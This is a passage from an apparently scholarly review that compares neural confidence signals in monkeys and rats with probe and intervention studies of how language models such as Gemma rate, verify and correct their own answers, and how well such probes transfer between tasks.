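| Frontal eye field | 87 | 0 | 16.4 | 16.1 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 112 | 4 | 21.9 | 22.0 |
| Supplementary eye field | 133 | 20 | 23.6 | 21.3 |

Chance would produce about five such neurons in the prefrontal sample and six in the supplementary eye field, so only the supplementary eye field had more than expected. Of its 20 such neurons, 14 fired more before high bets and six fired less. Across the whole area, the difference was only about a tenth of the firing rate. It was present in the last fifth of a second before the monkey could report its choice, and it lasted through the gap between choice and bet. It disappeared when the betting targets came on, possibly because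 the two groups of neurons canceled out, and returned after the bet. The supplementary eye field also distinguished high from low bets after wrong choices, which the other two areas did not do between choice and bet.

The neurons' firing didn't vary with the interval between the target and the squares, so the signal doesn't simply reflect how hard the trial was. But it is poor evidence for a separate evaluator, because 15 of the 20 neurons also carried a signal about the decision, and the two signals arose at nearly the same time. Middlebrooks and Sommer suggest that the decision signal may become the monitoring signal by outlasting the choice. If so, e would be a lingering copy of d, which can support a sensible bet but can't show that the choice was wrong. Middlebrooks and Sommer also found little or no sign of neurons that signaled errors as such.

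The neurons may also have signaled the reward that the monkey expected. Middlebrooks and Sommer argue against this because firing differed between high bets after correct choices and high bets after wrong ones, and a monkey that bets high presumably expects a high reward either way. Their argument assumes that the monkey expects the same reward from every high bet. But a monkey should expect more from a high bet when it is nearly certain than when it is only fairly sure, and it will more often be correct when it is nearly certain. Varying expectations of reward could therefore produce the same difference in firing.

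The lack of a signal in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is less informative than the signal in the supplementary eye field, because the electrodes sampled only the rear part of a large and varied region. The frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, is another candidate. Fleming and Daw cite recordings from monkeys in which neurons there reflected the choice just made, and did so differently for right and wrong choices, before feedback arrived.

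### Changing confidence without changing accuracy

Confident choices are mostly correct, so neurons that reflect only the quality of a decision will also correlate with bets. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using stimuli that change confidence but not accuracy. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* (Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues, 2021) analyzes such an experiment. Koizumi and colleagues had shown people moving dots and doubled the density of the dots while keeping the same fraction moving together. People were about as accurate as before, but more confident.

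In *Superior colliculus signals decisions rather than confidence*, Grimaldi (2018) applied the same logic to the superior colliculus, a structure below the cortex that also helps control eye movements. When accuracy and confidence rose and fell together, its neurons seemed to signal both, much as LIP neurons do. In a task that separated the two, only a few individual neurons had a signal specific to confidence. Odegaard and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion after finding that the combined activity of many neurons in the colliculus tracked the probability of being right more closely than it tracked the monkeys' confidence. The monkeys' confidence must therefore have depended partly on something most of these neurons did not signal. The LIP experiments described earlier did not separate accuracy from confidence in this way, so most LIP neurons might also lack a signal specific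 to confidence.

Maniscalco and colleagues suggest that the missing signal might reflect the evidence for the chosen side alone. In their model, one unit adds up the evidence for right and another the evidence for left. Other units compute the difference between these totals, and the model chooses a side when the difference reaches a threshold. Confidence comes a little later and depends only on the chosen side's total. If the two totals are 10 and 4 on one trial and 16 and 10 on another, the difference is 6 both times, but confidence is higher on the second trial.

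The main model and a rival in which confidence also came from the difference could both reproduce the extra confidence that people had with dense dots. But the rival required dense dots to raise sensory noise by about 68 percent, while the main model required only about 9 percent. The rival also overestimated the effect of density on reaction time by about 45 milliseconds, compared with about 3.5 for the main model.

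In this model, confidence has its own variable and units but does not evaluate the decision. It doesn't depend on the total evidence for the unchosen side, so it can't reflect that the other answer has become the better one. A signal can therefore be separate from the decision variable and still be first-order. The behavior also doesn't prove that the units are separate, because the networks of Webb and colleagues developed a similar bias while using one shared variable. In people, the reliance on evidence for the chosen side may also depend on training. Maniscalco and colleagues report that one sign of this reliance almost disappeared once people received feedback on their accuracy and confidence.

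Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris (2025), in *Sensory population activity reveals downstream confidence computations in the primate visual system*, studied the input to the decision. They recorded from the primary visual cortex, where visual information first reaches the cortex, while monkeys judged the orientation of ambiguous images and reported their confidence. The monkeys' choices fitted a calculation that finds the most likely interpretation of the visual response. Their confidence fitted a different calculation, which assesses whether that response will lead to a reliable decision. The researchers infer that both calculations take place further along the visual pathway.

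This is good evidence that confidence is more than the distance of the decision variable from zero. If it were only that distance, the readout of visual cortex activity that best predicts the choice should also best predict confidence. But the recordings come from the visual cortex, so they can't show which area calculates confidence. The brain could also assess the quality of a visual response without knowing the choice. This assessment resembles the separate cue to visibility in Rausch and Zehetleitner's model. Such a cue could make a monkey less sure after a poor view, but the monkey couldn't use it alone to detect that it had picked the wrong orientation.

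### Disturbing confidence and sparing the choice

The evidence that confidence depends on a particular brain area is stronger if disturbing that area changes confidence but leaves choices as good as before. Fleming and Daw describe an example in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. When Komura and colleagues silenced neurons there with a drug, monkeys opted out more often but judged the direction of motion just as well. In rats, silencing the orbitofrontal cortex similarly disrupts their waiting but not their choices.

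An animal that opts out more often may only have become more cautious, so a weaker link between confidence and accuracy is stronger evidence of impaired metacognition. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement*, the experiment in which monkeys kept pressing a picture while they waited for water, tested this link by applying single magnetic pulses to area 46d, part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The results indicate that the area supports metacognition independently of how well the monkeys do the task, and that the timing of the pulse matters. Middlebrooks and Sommer may therefore have missed a role for the prefrontal cortex in metacognition, although their monkeys showed confidence by betting instead of waiting.

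These interventions show that reports of confidence depend on tissue that isn't needed for the choices, but not that this tissue has evidence of its own. Damage to an area that only converted d into a waiting time would also disrupt the wait and leave the choice intact. This result may not even require separate tissue, since noise in a shared layer had a similar effect in the networks of Webb and colleagues.

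Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues separated evaluation from decision in time by having four macaques judge a task before doing it (*Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, 2026). On each trial, the monkey chose which of two patches of moving dots it would be tested on. One patch guaranteed a reward for a correct answer, but its motion could be hard to see. The other had obvious motion, but a correct answer earned a reward only with a probability indicated by the number of dots. The chosen patch then turned by 90 degrees, so the monkey could not work out the answer in advance.

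The monkeys tended to choose the harder patch when its motion was clearer or when the other patch offered worse odds. One monkey did not generally consider how clear the motion was, but all four did when the motion was fairly strong. Brain imaging linked the monkey's chance of answering correctly to area 45a, in the lower side part of the prefrontal cortex, and the odds set by the experimenter to the neighboring area 47/12o. Miyamoto and colleagues then disrupted each area with ultrasound and interpreted the combined results as evidence that the two areas have these different roles.

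The monkeys were making a forecast, which they could have based on how often they had succeeded at each strength of motion. The study therefore doesn't show that they evaluated a particular choice. But it separates an animal's chance of performing well from its chance of being rewarded, which the recordings in LIP and the supplementary eye field could not do.

### What monkey orbitofrontal neurons signal

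Area 47/12o lies at the border of the orbitofrontal cortex, and its activity reflected the odds set by the experimenter more than the monkey's own performance. Single neurons inside the orbitofrontal cortex also respond to such odds. O'Neill and Schultz (2018), in *Predictive coding of the statistical parameters of uncertain rewards by orbitofrontal neurons*, recorded 170 of them in two monkeys. Before each reward, the monkey saw either one bar, whose height showed exactly how much juice was coming, or two bars, which meant it would get one of two amounts with equal probability. A wider gap between the two bars meant greater risk.

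Of the 126 neurons that responded to the pictures, 42 reflected the average amount of juice to expect, 21 the probability of the reward and 13 the risk, and few reflected more than one of these. Most of the neurons that reflected the average responded similarly to a guaranteed 0.3 milliliters and to gambles that averaged 0.3 milliliters, even though the gambles never delivered that amount. But the monkeys only had to remember where the picture had been and look there. The uncertainty came entirely from the picture and didn't depend on whether the monkey had made a difficult judgment correctly.

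These results are compatible with the rat findings. In the rat experiments, reward depended on choosing correctly, so a neuron that predicts reward in general would behave like a confidence neuron. Such a neuron would still need an estimate of correctness as input, because the rats' neurons distinguished right from wrong choices for the same mixture of odors. On this reading, the rat orbitofrontal cortex uses confidence to predict reward, and the confidence may come from elsewhere. Recordings during difficult perceptual decisions could test whether the monkey orbitofrontal cortex receives the same input.

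A preprint from November 2025, *Selective engagement of the primate orbitofrontal cortex*, reports recordings from large groups of neurons in that area in one monkey. The neurons were strongly active when the monkey made value-based decisions. They were barely engaged during perceptual decisions, when neither single neurons nor the population carried significant information about the task's features. The preprint's explanation is that the orbitofrontal cortex is specialized for value.

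This makes it less likely that the rat result extends to monkeys, but one animal is not enough to rule it out. The rats also had to decide how long to wait for a reward, so confidence was useful for predicting whether it would come. A monkey that only has to report what it sees has less reason to make that prediction. The fairest comparison would be to record from the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys that make a hard perceptual choice and then wait for a delayed reward. If the neurons still didn't distinguish right from wrong choices that were equally difficult, we could conclude that the two species probably differ.

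Lesion studies also give some reason to doubt that the primate orbitofrontal cortex evaluates confidence, at least for memory. Monkeys with orbitofrontal damage can still judge whether they have remembered something correctly, while damage to the upper part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex impairs that judgment. So far, there is good evidence for confidence neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex only in rats. Recordings from monkeys have found signals for value, reward probability and risk instead, so it would be misleading to require a language model to have an orbitofrontal-like confidence signal because primates have one.

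## Whether language models evaluate their answers separately from producing them

If a language model has an evaluator like the one Fleming and Daw describe, the answer-logit difference can't be it. The post-answer activation, the model's state at the first token after the answer, is a better candidate. By then the model has processed the whole answer, so it could compute something that was not available while it was choosing the words.

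### When a model forms its confidence

A model that states 80 percent confidence might work out the number only when asked, or it might assess each answer as it finishes and retrieve that assessment later. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues call these just-in-time computation and cached retrieval. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. After the model answered, they showed it the question and its answer in a new prompt, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence using one of ten categories. The post-answer activation is the model's state at that line break, which forms before the model reads the request.

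| Intervention | What the experimenters did | Result at the post-answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Added a high- or low-confidence direction | Ratings rose or fell, most at layers 21 to 25 of 62 |
| Patching | Blanked out the answer, then restored one activation | About 24 percent of the lost confidence returned (layer 25) |
| Noising | Replaced the activation with an average | Ratings became partly disrupted |
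| Swapping | Inserted the activation from another question | Ratings moved toward the other question's confidence |
| Blocking | Stopped the last token of the prompt from reading it | About 21 percent of ratings changed |

The swap matters most for interpreting the other tests because it shifted ratings toward the model's confidence on the question that supplied the activation. Patching alone might work because the restored activation contains the answer, which later layers could then evaluate. If so, an activation from another question should disrupt the rating in the same way whether the model's answer to that question was confident or doubtful.

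To test just-in-time computation directly, Kumaran and colleagues stopped the last token of the prompt from reading the question and answer. About 10 percent of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant token. The last token therefore seems to get its information from the post-answer token rather than by rereading the answer.

All of these effects are partial. Blocking the direct route had an effect only with a very short prompt, presumably because in a longer one the information can also pass through other tokens. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, averaging away the post-answer activation had no effect, probably because the written reasoning also carried the information. There is good evidence that cached retrieval is one route to stated confidence, but Kumaran and colleagues don't claim it is the only one.

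### More than token probabilities

A cached signal might store only the probabilities the model assigned to its answer's tokens, rather than a separate evaluation of the answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with six summaries of those probabilities, such as the average and the lowest. Together, these explained 10 percent of the variance in verbal confidence, and the post-answer activation explained a further 38 percent. Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model picks its first word, had no effect on the later confidence rating.

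Verbal confidence therefore reflects more than token probabilities. But token probabilities are only a rough measure of how strongly a model favors an answer. A model that is certain the answer is John F. Kennedy may split its probability between the full name and "JFK", which makes it look less certain than it is. A better first-order measure might explain some of the extra 38 percent. That figure also comes from layer 40, well above the layers where the interventions worked best, so the probe may be reading information that has little influence on the rating.

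In Fleming and Daw's second-order account, making a choice can itself inform confidence in it. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that models stated before and after answering, on 1,800 questions in each domain. Confidence stated after answering was better calibrated and predicted correctness better in nearly all settings. The gains were mostly modest and were largest in mathematics. They fit the second-order account, but they could also arise because a written solution gives the model new material to check, much as late evidence can change a monkey's mind.

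### Answer, rate, verify, retry

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked whether the post-answer activation also helps a model find its mistakes. Gemma 3 27B first answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence in each answer. It then received each question and answer again and judged, with a single letter, whether the answer was correct. Finally, it received its own verdict and answered the question again.

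The model was initially right 75.5 percent of the time. It endorsed 98 percent of its correct answers but also 68 percent of its incorrect ones. When it rejected an answer, however, the answer was wrong about five times in six.

Confidence could predict these verdicts merely because it predicts correctness, so the most informative analysis looks only at wrong answers and tests whether confidence predicts which ones the model will reject. Token probabilities performed at about chance, with an AUROC of 0.48, while verbal confidence reached 0.74. An appendix gives 0.53 and 0.70 for the same comparison, which does not change the conclusion. Lower token probabilities therefore do not explain why the model rejects some of its errors and accepts others.

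A probe trained on the post-answer activation predicted the verdict on errors with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of token probabilities and verbal confidence. Kumaran and colleagues take this to mean that the model has more information about its own accuracy than it states. But across all questions, the probe's score correlated much more closely with the strength of the coming verdict (0.91) than with whether the answer was right (0.46). The result shows that the verdict largely exists before the model is asked for it, but not that the verdict is well informed.

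Predicting which errors the model can fix is a harder test, because it depends on whether the model contains the right answer. The model changed 856 of its wrong answers on the second attempt, and about a third of the new answers were right. Neither verbal confidence nor the strength of the verdict predicted which changes would succeed. The post-answer activation did, but only with an AUROC of 0.614 (0.679 for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B). This is weak evidence that the model had information that it did not use in its first answer.

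Overall accuracy rose to 79.2 percent on the second attempt. Kumaran and colleagues argue that such a gain requires a different kind of access to the model's knowledge, since the first answer was already the one the model rated most probable and there was no reasoning to revisit. But the instructions for the first answer forbade reasoning, whereas the second answers were often discursive and sometimes included it. The model also changed 27 percent of the wrong answers it had just endorsed, and those changes produced correct answers about as often as its changes to other wrong answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from being able to reason on the second attempt rather than from detecting errors.

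### What restoring and erasing the activation establish

To test whether the post-answer activation causes error detection, Kumaran and colleagues blanked out the answer in the verification prompt. They measured detection with a sensitivity score, where 0 means the verdicts don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Blanking the answer lowered the score from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original post-answer activation at layer 30, with the answer still blank, raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74 percent of the drop. Restoring the activation at the next token had no effect, although a probe could read the verdict there too.

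Erasing only the post-answer activation, with the answer left intact, did not reduce detection at any layer. Erasing the last token of the answer abolished detection at the early and middle layers. At layer 27, where detection was beginning to recover, the score was 0.82 with the last answer token erased and 0.31 with the post-answer activation erased as well.

The post-answer activation can carry enough information for most of the model's error detection, but the model doesn't need it, most likely because the last answer token holds the same information. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single place in the network that evaluates answers, as it may be in the monkey's frontal cortex. The patching result is also ambiguous, because the restored activation might contain the answer as well as a judgment of it. The swap resolved this ambiguity for verbal confidence. A swap between endorsed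 and rejected answers would show whether the answer or the judgment restores detection.

### Is the extra signal about correctness?

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a second-order architecture, with one signal that produces the answer and a partly independent one that evaluates it. They argue in part that a first-order system cannot judge its own answer wrong, but that is true only when there are two options. In an open trivia question, the top answer may have only a 30 percent chance of being right, and a first-order system could correctly judge that it is probably wrong. The fact that the model rejects some of its answers is therefore weak evidence for a second-order architecture. The finding that token probabilities don't predict which wrong answers the model rejects is stronger evidence.

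The study also tested whether the verdict signal merely reflects how hard the question is. For each question, 20 answers were sampled from the model, and a second probe was trained to predict how many would be right. The directions of the two probes were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.007, but probes with low similarity can still make much the same predictions. Another probe in the study had a similarity of only 0.13 to the main one and still predicted the verdicts on trivia nearly as well (0.934 against 0.986). The better evidence that the signal reflects more than difficulty is that the activation still helped to predict revisions and their success after the analysis included the model's record over the 20 samples.

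A partly independent signal can expose errors only if its independent part is informative about the correct answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) casts doubt on whether verbal confidence meets this condition. The study used multiple-choice questions, where each option is a single letter, so differences in wording can't distort the token probabilities. In four models on two sets of questions, Kumaran removed from verbal confidence everything that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would later keep or withdraw its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than guessing (median AUROC 0.49).

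The post-answer activation of a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, showed the same imbalance. It predicted whether the model would stand by its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.66, about as well as the model's stated confidence and token probabilities combined. Before the model answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so both signals develop mostly as the model answers.

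Kumaran still regards verbal confidence as a second-order signal, built after the choice from additional cues. In their work on answer logits, Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the logit difference and verbal confidence belong to different levels of one hierarchy. But a signal can be separate from the choice and add no information about whether it is right. For example, a tendency to be cautious about certain topics would fit these results. For multiple-choice questions, the evidence supports a separate disposition to stand by an answer better than a separate source of evidence about the answer. The trivia results make such a source more plausible, mainly because the activation weakly predicted which errors the model could fix.

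These studies share a first author at Google DeepMind, and independent work bears on their claim only indirectly. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took wrong answers that two 3-billion-parameter models had given with high confidence, replaced each with the right answer, changed nothing else, and had the model rate it. Confidence rose in some cases but fell sharply in others. Where it fell, the evaluation shared the mistake behind the original answer, as happens in Fleming and Daw's model when the noise in the two signals is strongly correlated. This would help explain why Gemma rates two thirds of its errors as correct.

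Zhao and colleagues traced the inflated confidence to a small set of components in the middle and late layers, acting at the last token before the rating. They did not test the post-answer token, so their result is not evidence for or against cached retrieval. It suggests that a model can distort its confidence while putting it into words, regardless of what it stored earlier.

### Answers the model did not write

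Gemma may judge its own answers as a teacher marks an exam, evaluating them without monitoring the thinking that produced them. Kumaran and colleagues gave it wrong answers that GPT-4o had written for 1,929 of the trivia questions, labeled as "the candidate's answer". Gemma endorsed 31 percent of the plausible answers, 11 percent of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2 percent of the unrelated ones. In the same experiment, it endorsed 59 percent of its own wrong answers. A probe trained on verdicts about Gemma's own answers also predicted its verdicts on GPT-4o's clearly wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.84, so the same process seems to judge both.

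The lower rates don't show that Gemma judges others' answers better than its own. Its own errors were all on questions it got wrong, whereas GPT-4o's wrong answers were spread over all the questions, including the many that Gemma could answer. Wrong answers to those are easier to reject. Anyone who knows the capital of Australia, for example, will easily reject Sydney. A fair comparison would use only questions that Gemma gets wrong, with wrong answers from others that it finds as plausible as its own.

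Studies that compare models with each other also find little sign that a model has special access to its own reliability. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict, given a question and a response, whether the response was correct. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. In another comparison, the two models predicted either one's correctness about equally well. A model with private knowledge of its own reliability should have been better than the other model at judging its own answers.

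In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found a reason such tests could miss private knowledge. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal state after reading the question or that of a different model. Across all questions, a model's own state had no consistent advantage. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions, so a signal that predicted one model's success could also predict the other's. On factual questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own state was the better predictor, typically by about 0.02 in AUROC. It had no such advantage in mathematics. Models therefore seem to have a little private information about what they can recall. Because the probes used states from before any answer, the result concerns forecasts and leaves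 open whether a model has special access to an answer it has just given.

Models also respond differently to an answer depending on whether it is labeled as their own or the user's, which complicates comparisons between a model's own answers and other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The 14 models reached the right answer less often when the error was in their own reply, with an average shortfall of 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the shortfall, so the models could recognize these errors but did not start correcting them on their own. Because the experimenter wrote the error in both conditions, Tsui attributes the effect to the text's role in the conversation, not to who produced it.

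The objection has a good partial answer. Fleming and Daw's evaluator judges its own choice much as it would judge another person's, so a second-order system should also be able to detect errors in other people's answers. The results with GPT-4o's answers are therefore consistent with a second-order architecture and challenge only the further claim that the model is monitoring its own thinking.

Even that further claim holds in some form, because a language model's internal state at each token depends only on the text so far. If the model rereads its answer after exactly the same text, it recreates the states that produced the answer, so reading the answer can't be cleanly separated from inspecting its origin. In these experiments, though, the text before the answer differed because the rating used a different prompt. Gemma's confidence ratings in the two prompts had a correlation of only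 0.63.

There is also direct evidence that some models consult their earlier states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, forced an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply, the model tended to answer that the word was intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the activations. The effect was clearest in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study. But the model was judging whether it had meant to write the word, not whether an answer was correct.

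### Holding the text constant

An experiment on confidence could borrow this method. The experimenter would have a model answer a trivia question normally, then answer it again while disturbing its activations at the token before the answer, where it picks its first word. The experimenter would keep only the cases where the two answers match exactly. In each version, the model would then rate and verify its answer in the same conversation, with the activations from producing it still in place. The two versions would differ only in how the model produced the answer.

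If the model were less confident in an answer it had produced with weakened recall, its evaluation would depend on its own processing, whereas unchanged ratings would mean it was judging the text. Because any damage to the network might lower confidence, the experiment would need a control disturbance of equal size that leaves the answer's probability unchanged. The experimenter should also repeat the test with several kinds of disturbance, since a model might be sensitive to only some traces of its processing.

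One existing result suggests that language models evaluate their answers by judging the text. When Kumaran and colleagues intervened at the token before the answer, later confidence did not change. They count this as evidence for a separate evaluation, and it does suggest that the evaluation doesn't rely on the signal that selected the first word. But an evaluator that ignores how the answer was produced is closer to someone judging another person's answer than to someone monitoring their own thinking. The result can't settle which of these the model does, because the answer was already written in the prompt and the disturbed activations had no part in producing it.

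## Whether confidence carries over from one task to another

Most of the evidence that language models evaluate their answers comes from trivia questions, and most recordings of confidence neurons come from animals doing a single task. A signal that predicts accuracy in only one task may be a learned cue to what makes that task hard. For example, a probe trained on trivia may have learned to detect questions about obscure people, which models usually get wrong, but this wouldn't help it predict errors in algebra.

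Comparing right and wrong choices about the same stimulus rules out the simplest cues of this kind, but not Kiani and Shadlen's explanation that reward has taught the monkey to bet according to the state of its own decision circuit. Testing the monkey on a new task can narrow this explanation. If it bets sensibly from the first trials, before reward could have taught it anything about the new task, it must be using something the two tasks share.

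### Behavior, neurons and readouts

Researchers use "transfer" for three different findings, about behavior, neurons and readouts.

Behavior transfers if an animal that has learned to bet or wait in one task does so appropriately in another. This is the easiest kind of transfer to observe, but different signals could drive the animal's behavior in the two tasks. The animal could also rely on a crude cue that works in both. Animals often answer slowly when a decision is hard, so one that had learned to bet low after a slow answer would bet fairly well in almost any task.

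A neuron is shared if it tracks confidence in both tasks, but it may do so in incompatible ways. For example, it might fire more when a rat is sure about an odor and less when the rat is sure about a sound. A brain area that treated high firing as a sign of confidence would then mistake the rat's confidence about sounds for doubt.

A confidence readout, such as a weighted sum of neurons' firing or a probe on a model's activations, transfers if it is fitted to one task and works unchanged in another. Weaker transfer requires only that the readout score right answers above wrong ones in the new task, which AUROC measures. Stricter transfer requires that the same score correspond to the same chance of being right in both tasks. An animal that used one rule to decide how long to wait in every task would need the stricter kind.

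### Odors, sounds and new stimuli in rats

Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior- And Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, argue that a confidence signal can support metacognition only if it is abstract, meaning that it should arise whatever the source of the evidence and guide more than one behavior. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats that made some choices by smell and others by sound. Single neurons encoded the probability that a choice was correct, whichever sense the rat had used. The neurons' activity also predicted how long the rat would wait for a reward and how it would adjust its strategy on later choices.

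This is good evidence that the two tasks share neurons, and it makes it unlikely that the neurons were responding to a cue tied to particular odors. It is weaker evidence that a readout would work in an unfamiliar task, because the rats had to learn both kinds of decision. It also doesn't separate confidence from expected reward, since correct choices earned a reward in both tasks.

A 2022 conference abstract by Christensen, Ott and colleagues describes a harder test, in which rats had to judge their confidence while still learning what new stimuli meant. As the rats' accuracy improved, their confidence became more variable and better calibrated, which matched a model that computes confidence statistically. Confidence neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex remained stable during learning. Learned cues to difficulty can't easily explain this result, because a rat can't know in advance which new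 stimuli will be hard. But the neurons could still be predicting reward, because a rat also has more reason to expect a reward as it learns the task.

### Perception and memory in monkeys

Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007) trained rhesus monkeys to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks and then gave them a memory task. The monkeys immediately bet more on their right answers than on their wrong ones. This is a strong form of behavioral transfer, because they had no chance to learn which memory problems were hard before betting on them. They may still have used a general cue, such as their own hesitation.

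Later work makes that cue less likely. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement* (Cai and colleagues, 2022), in which monkeys held their hand on a picture while waiting for water, also compared perception with memory. In the perception task, four macaques judged which of two pictures had the higher or lower resolution. In the memory task, they watched a four-second video and then chose which of two frames had appeared earlier. Both tasks used the same pool of pictures. Slow answers were more often wrong in both tasks, so hesitation would have been a useful cue, but the monkeys' answering speed did not correlate with how long they waited.

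Cai and colleagues found that waiting time predicted accuracy in both tasks, with no significant difference in how well it predicted each. They nevertheless conclude that macaque metacognition is highly specific to memory or perception. Their main measure was metacognitive efficiency, the same kind of ratio Servajean and Servajean used for language models. Across 80 pairs of daily scores, the monkeys' accuracy on one task correlated with their accuracy on the other (0.27), but their efficiency did not (0.11).

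The conclusion is too strong for these numbers. With 80 pairs, correlations of 0.27 and 0.11 could easily differ by chance, and noise in the daily efficiency scores would weaken any correlation between them. In a more persuasive analysis, efficiency scores were more alike in different monkeys doing the same task than in the same monkey doing different tasks. But one shared confidence signal could produce that result if it received noisier information in one of the tasks. Efficiency measures how well monkeys use their confidence in each task, so it is weak evidence of whether the confidence comes from one source.

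The magnetic pulses in the same study can't settle this either, because Cai and colleagues applied them only during the perception task. The researchers suggest that area 46d may serve both kinds of judgment, since imaging studies have linked the same region to judgments of memory. To test this, they would have to disrupt the area in the same monkeys during both tasks.

Lesions make it possible to compare confidence across tasks, because the damage is the same in every task. In *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019) studied three monkeys with damage to the upper dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, three with orbitofrontal damage and seven healthy ones. Each monkey touched a cross on a screen and later had to choose which of two crosses was in the same place as the first. The delay varied between 1 and 16 seconds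 in one version of the task, and the distance between the two crosses varied in the other. The monkeys gave no separate report of confidence, so the researchers counted fast answers as confident ones.

Neither dorsolateral nor orbitofrontal damage significantly reduced the monkeys' accuracy. Dorsolateral damage weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the distance varied, but not when the delay varied or in a card-sorting task. Orbitofrontal damage did not weaken it in either version of the memory task. The evidence that the two brain areas differ is stronger than the evidence that dorsolateral damage affects the two versions differently. A significant effect in one version and a non-significant effect in the other don't establish that the effects differ. When Kwok and colleagues compared the two versions directly, the difference just missed significance on two measures (p =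 0.08 and 0.07) and was further from it on the third (p = 0.21). If the difference is real, a brain area can be necessary for judging one kind of spatial memory problem but unnecessary for a very similar one.

General and task-specific signals can also coexist. Fu and colleagues reported in 2022 that neurons in the human medial frontal cortex signaled errors, and conflict between competing responses, in two tasks. Some neurons did this in both tasks and others in only one, and the two kinds were intermixed. Their combined activity allowed a readout that generalized across the tasks while preserving information specific to each. The study examined errors and conflict rather than graded confidence, but confidence neurons could be arranged the same way. A readout fitted to one task would then partly work in another, because it would pick up both shared and task-specific signals.

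### Probes on new tasks

Testing whether a readout transfers is easier in a language model than in an animal, because researchers can fit a probe to one task and apply it to another without training the model on either. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted their probes to trivia questions and tested them on five other kinds of question. The table gives the range across their six models.

| Questions | AUROC of the trivia probe |
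|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| The country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Winners of Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 |
| Grade-school word problems | 0.50–0.60 |

Although the probe failed on other mathematics questions, it did well on ones like "What is 5 plus 2?" The classifier given only the question text scored between 0.34 and 0.53 on these, so the probe was using more than the cues this classifier had learned from trivia.

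Word problems take several steps, and the probe reads the model's state before the model has taken any of them. The state may contain little information about success at that point, but that can't fully explain the trivia probe's poor predictions, because probes fitted to the word problems themselves predicted success reasonably well. The state contains some relevant information, and the trivia probe reads the state along the wrong direction. Training the probe on more trivia did not help.

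These probes make forecasts, since the model hasn't answered yet. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reads the model's state at the end of the answer, which is closer to confidence in the strict sense. It found a similar pattern in seven sets of questions. Probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions, but not between those sets and questions about biology or mathematics.

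A probe's low score on a new task is weak evidence against transfer if a probe trained on that task scores no higher, so the most useful studies report both scores. *DUD* (2026) tested probes on different sets of factual questions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) tested whether probes could tell true statements from false ones when checking them required counting facts instead of just retrieving them. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) took a probe that detected errors in competition mathematics and applied it to school science questions.

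Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) made the widest comparison, covering 25 tasks, in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took internal states from a model's written reasoning and inserted them into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Their probes predicted which states would lead to the right answer. This is closer to detecting whether a state contains the solution than to detecting confidence in an answer.

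| Study | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC after transfer | AUROC of probes trained on the tested task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DUD* | Questions that combine several facts | Trivia | 0.83 | Less than 2% higher |
| *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* | An easier factual task | Counting facts | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | Competition mathematics | School science | 0.54–0.55 | 0.63–0.69 |
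| Mehrafarin and Konstas (Llama 3.1 8B) | Another task of the same type | Reasoning tasks | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Mehrafarin and Konstas (Llama 3.1 8B) | A task of a different type | Reasoning tasks | 0.65 | 0.84 |

Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar averages in Mehrafarin and Konstas's study (0.80 within a task, 0.67 between tasks of the same type and 0.62 between tasks of different types). In each model, 587 of the 600 pairings of different tasks scored above chance, so some transfer is common. It is usually much weaker than performance within a task, and it was weakest to and from arithmetic.

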